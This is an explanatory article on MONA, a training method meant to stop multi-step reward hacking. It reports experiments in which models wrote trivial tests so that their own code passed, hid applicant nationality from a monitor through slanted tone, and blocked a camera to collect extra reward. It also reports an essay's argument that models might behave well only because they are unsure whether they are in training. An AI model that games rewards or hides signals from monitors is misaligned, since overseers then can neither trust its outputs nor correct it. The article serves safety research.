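How much performance an agent loses by being short-sighted depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, the agent learns an optimal policy for the full task. If approval equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

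### Three tests of MONA

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model earned reward when its program passed those tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model's choice of tests was no longer reinforced when its program passed them, and its program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA model earned less measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

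Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They think this prompt affected what the model explored, but both methods used it, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

In the other language-model experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

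MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained model had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

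This is good evidence of a hidden signal but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the outcome was similar. The model seems to have been reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designer expects one box per episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Here the approval came from the values of a policy that already solved the task as intended.

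*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary PPO training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA led to reward hacking in 0 per cent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

None of these tasks contains a loop. An agent tracing a nerve fibre gives up reward when it starts a U-turn and recovers it only later, so MONA should remove its reason to turn while a better step straight ahead is available. But the boat in CoastRunners earns points immediately when it hits a target, so a myopic boat will hit any target within reach unless the overseer's approval for heading towards the finish outweighs the points. A loop that gives reward at every step is closer to a repeated single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent through myopia alone.

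### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

MONA can also use a horizon of a fixed number of steps and apply the approval at the end. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox with value iteration. Each round of value iteration works back one more step from the rewards, so stopping after M rounds gives a horizon of M steps.

As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour. With random noise added to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task and needed to look further ahead. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which agents performed well without hacking. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

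The safe range also depended on the length of the hack. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the further ahead an agent could look without learning to block it. A designer who doesn't know how long the shortest hack is can't know the safe horizon in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

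These horizons don't translate directly into discount factors, which reduce the weight of later rewards gradually. A cut-off after ten steps counts the first ten rewards in full and ignores the rest. Unlike a discount factor, it therefore removes any incentive from later rewards without reducing the weight of earlier ones.

A longer horizon doesn't always give a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent with a short horizon can also find the first part of a long hack by chance if that part gives a high reward by itself. It may then need only a few more steps to exploit the hack.

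### The approval must not come from the outcome

Measuring an action's long-term promise by trying it and seeing what happens can bring reward hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would reach the decision that the applicant's nationality predicted.

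"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" recommends that overseers base approval on the consequences they expect, without observing them. The more approval depends on observed outcomes, the closer MONA gets to ordinary reinforcement learning. The two become the same if the overseer plays out the whole episode and gives the final reward as approval.

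Heath tested whether a program could learn to give the approval. The program used two classifiers, one to predict the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the other to predict the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares the best run with Farquhar and colleagues' data.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
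|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the method prevents hacking, because this agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, compared with around a million steps in the original experiment. It mostly failed to do anything useful, which Heath attributes to too little training. It could hardly push one box into the hole, so it had little chance to learn the longer hack. The method also needs examples of the hack to train the second classifier, whereas the appeal of MONA is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacking.

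Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can reduce performance even with a good overseer. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

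MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Designers can make steps smaller so that the overseer can judge each one, but they have to know how much damage an agent could do in a single step.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

A low discount factor (γ) makes an agent short-sighted, but unless γ is 0, a large enough delayed reward still affects its choices. In Lamont and colleagues' task at γ = 0.1, an exact planner would ignore the reward of 1,000 at the end of the chain but would pursue one above about 444,000.

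Unlike discounting, an episode boundary excludes all rewards after it, however large, and can leave earlier rewards at full value. The agent can still loop within the episode. MONA's training program cuts each run into one-step episodes, which has the same effect as setting γ = 0.

"Myopic" can also describe an agent that doesn't care about the future. This meaning concerns what the trained system aims for, while the other two concern the formula that trains it. The distinction hardly matters for a small agent that picks actions from a table of values, because at γ = 0 the table contains only immediate rewards. But a language model has abilities and tendencies from earlier training, and a myopic formula doesn't necessarily remove them.

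### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, argues that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. It illustrates the difference with a button that gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it every time.

The essay describes two ways in which even such an agent might refrain. One is superrationality, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. The agent may reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it ends up with 0. Refraining also benefits its successor, even though the agent doesn't care about its successor.

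Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose any agent that presses after step 1,000 receives the −10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns a probability of more than 10 per cent to being past step 1,000, its expected loss from pressing is greater than 1, so it refrains. The practical worry is that a system may behave well in training because it isn't sure whether it is in training or in use.

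A simpler gap is that training acts on behaviour, and many aims can produce the same behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A model might also pursue hacks because of a character its developers gave it, and a myopic reward would neither encourage nor prevent those hacks.

A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient methods work against superrational reasoning because they reinforce individual actions. Agents that meet such choices during training would learn to press the button, since pressing earns 1 more than refraining in the same episode, whatever the predecessor did. The commenter expects the opposite if developers select whole policies, for example by training many copies and keeping those with the best results. A policy that always refrains averages 0 per episode and one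 that always presses averages −9, so selection would keep the one that refrains.

The essay proposes designing agents to make decisions in a deliberately limited way, so that they would refuse such bargains and never consider which step they are on. Another commenter doubts that this is much easier than giving an agent the right goals. A third contributor argues that rewards and penalties alone are unlikely to produce myopic cognition, at least until researchers better understand what training tends to produce, and that developers will need to inspect a model's internal workings.

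Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't guarantee a myopic agent, but they argue that an agent is much less likely to stumble on a long-term hack than to find one through training that rewards the search. They also started one Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behavior in about the time it takes to learn the task from scratch. That agent was a small network with no other training, so the result is weak evidence about how MONA would affect a language model that already has its own aims.
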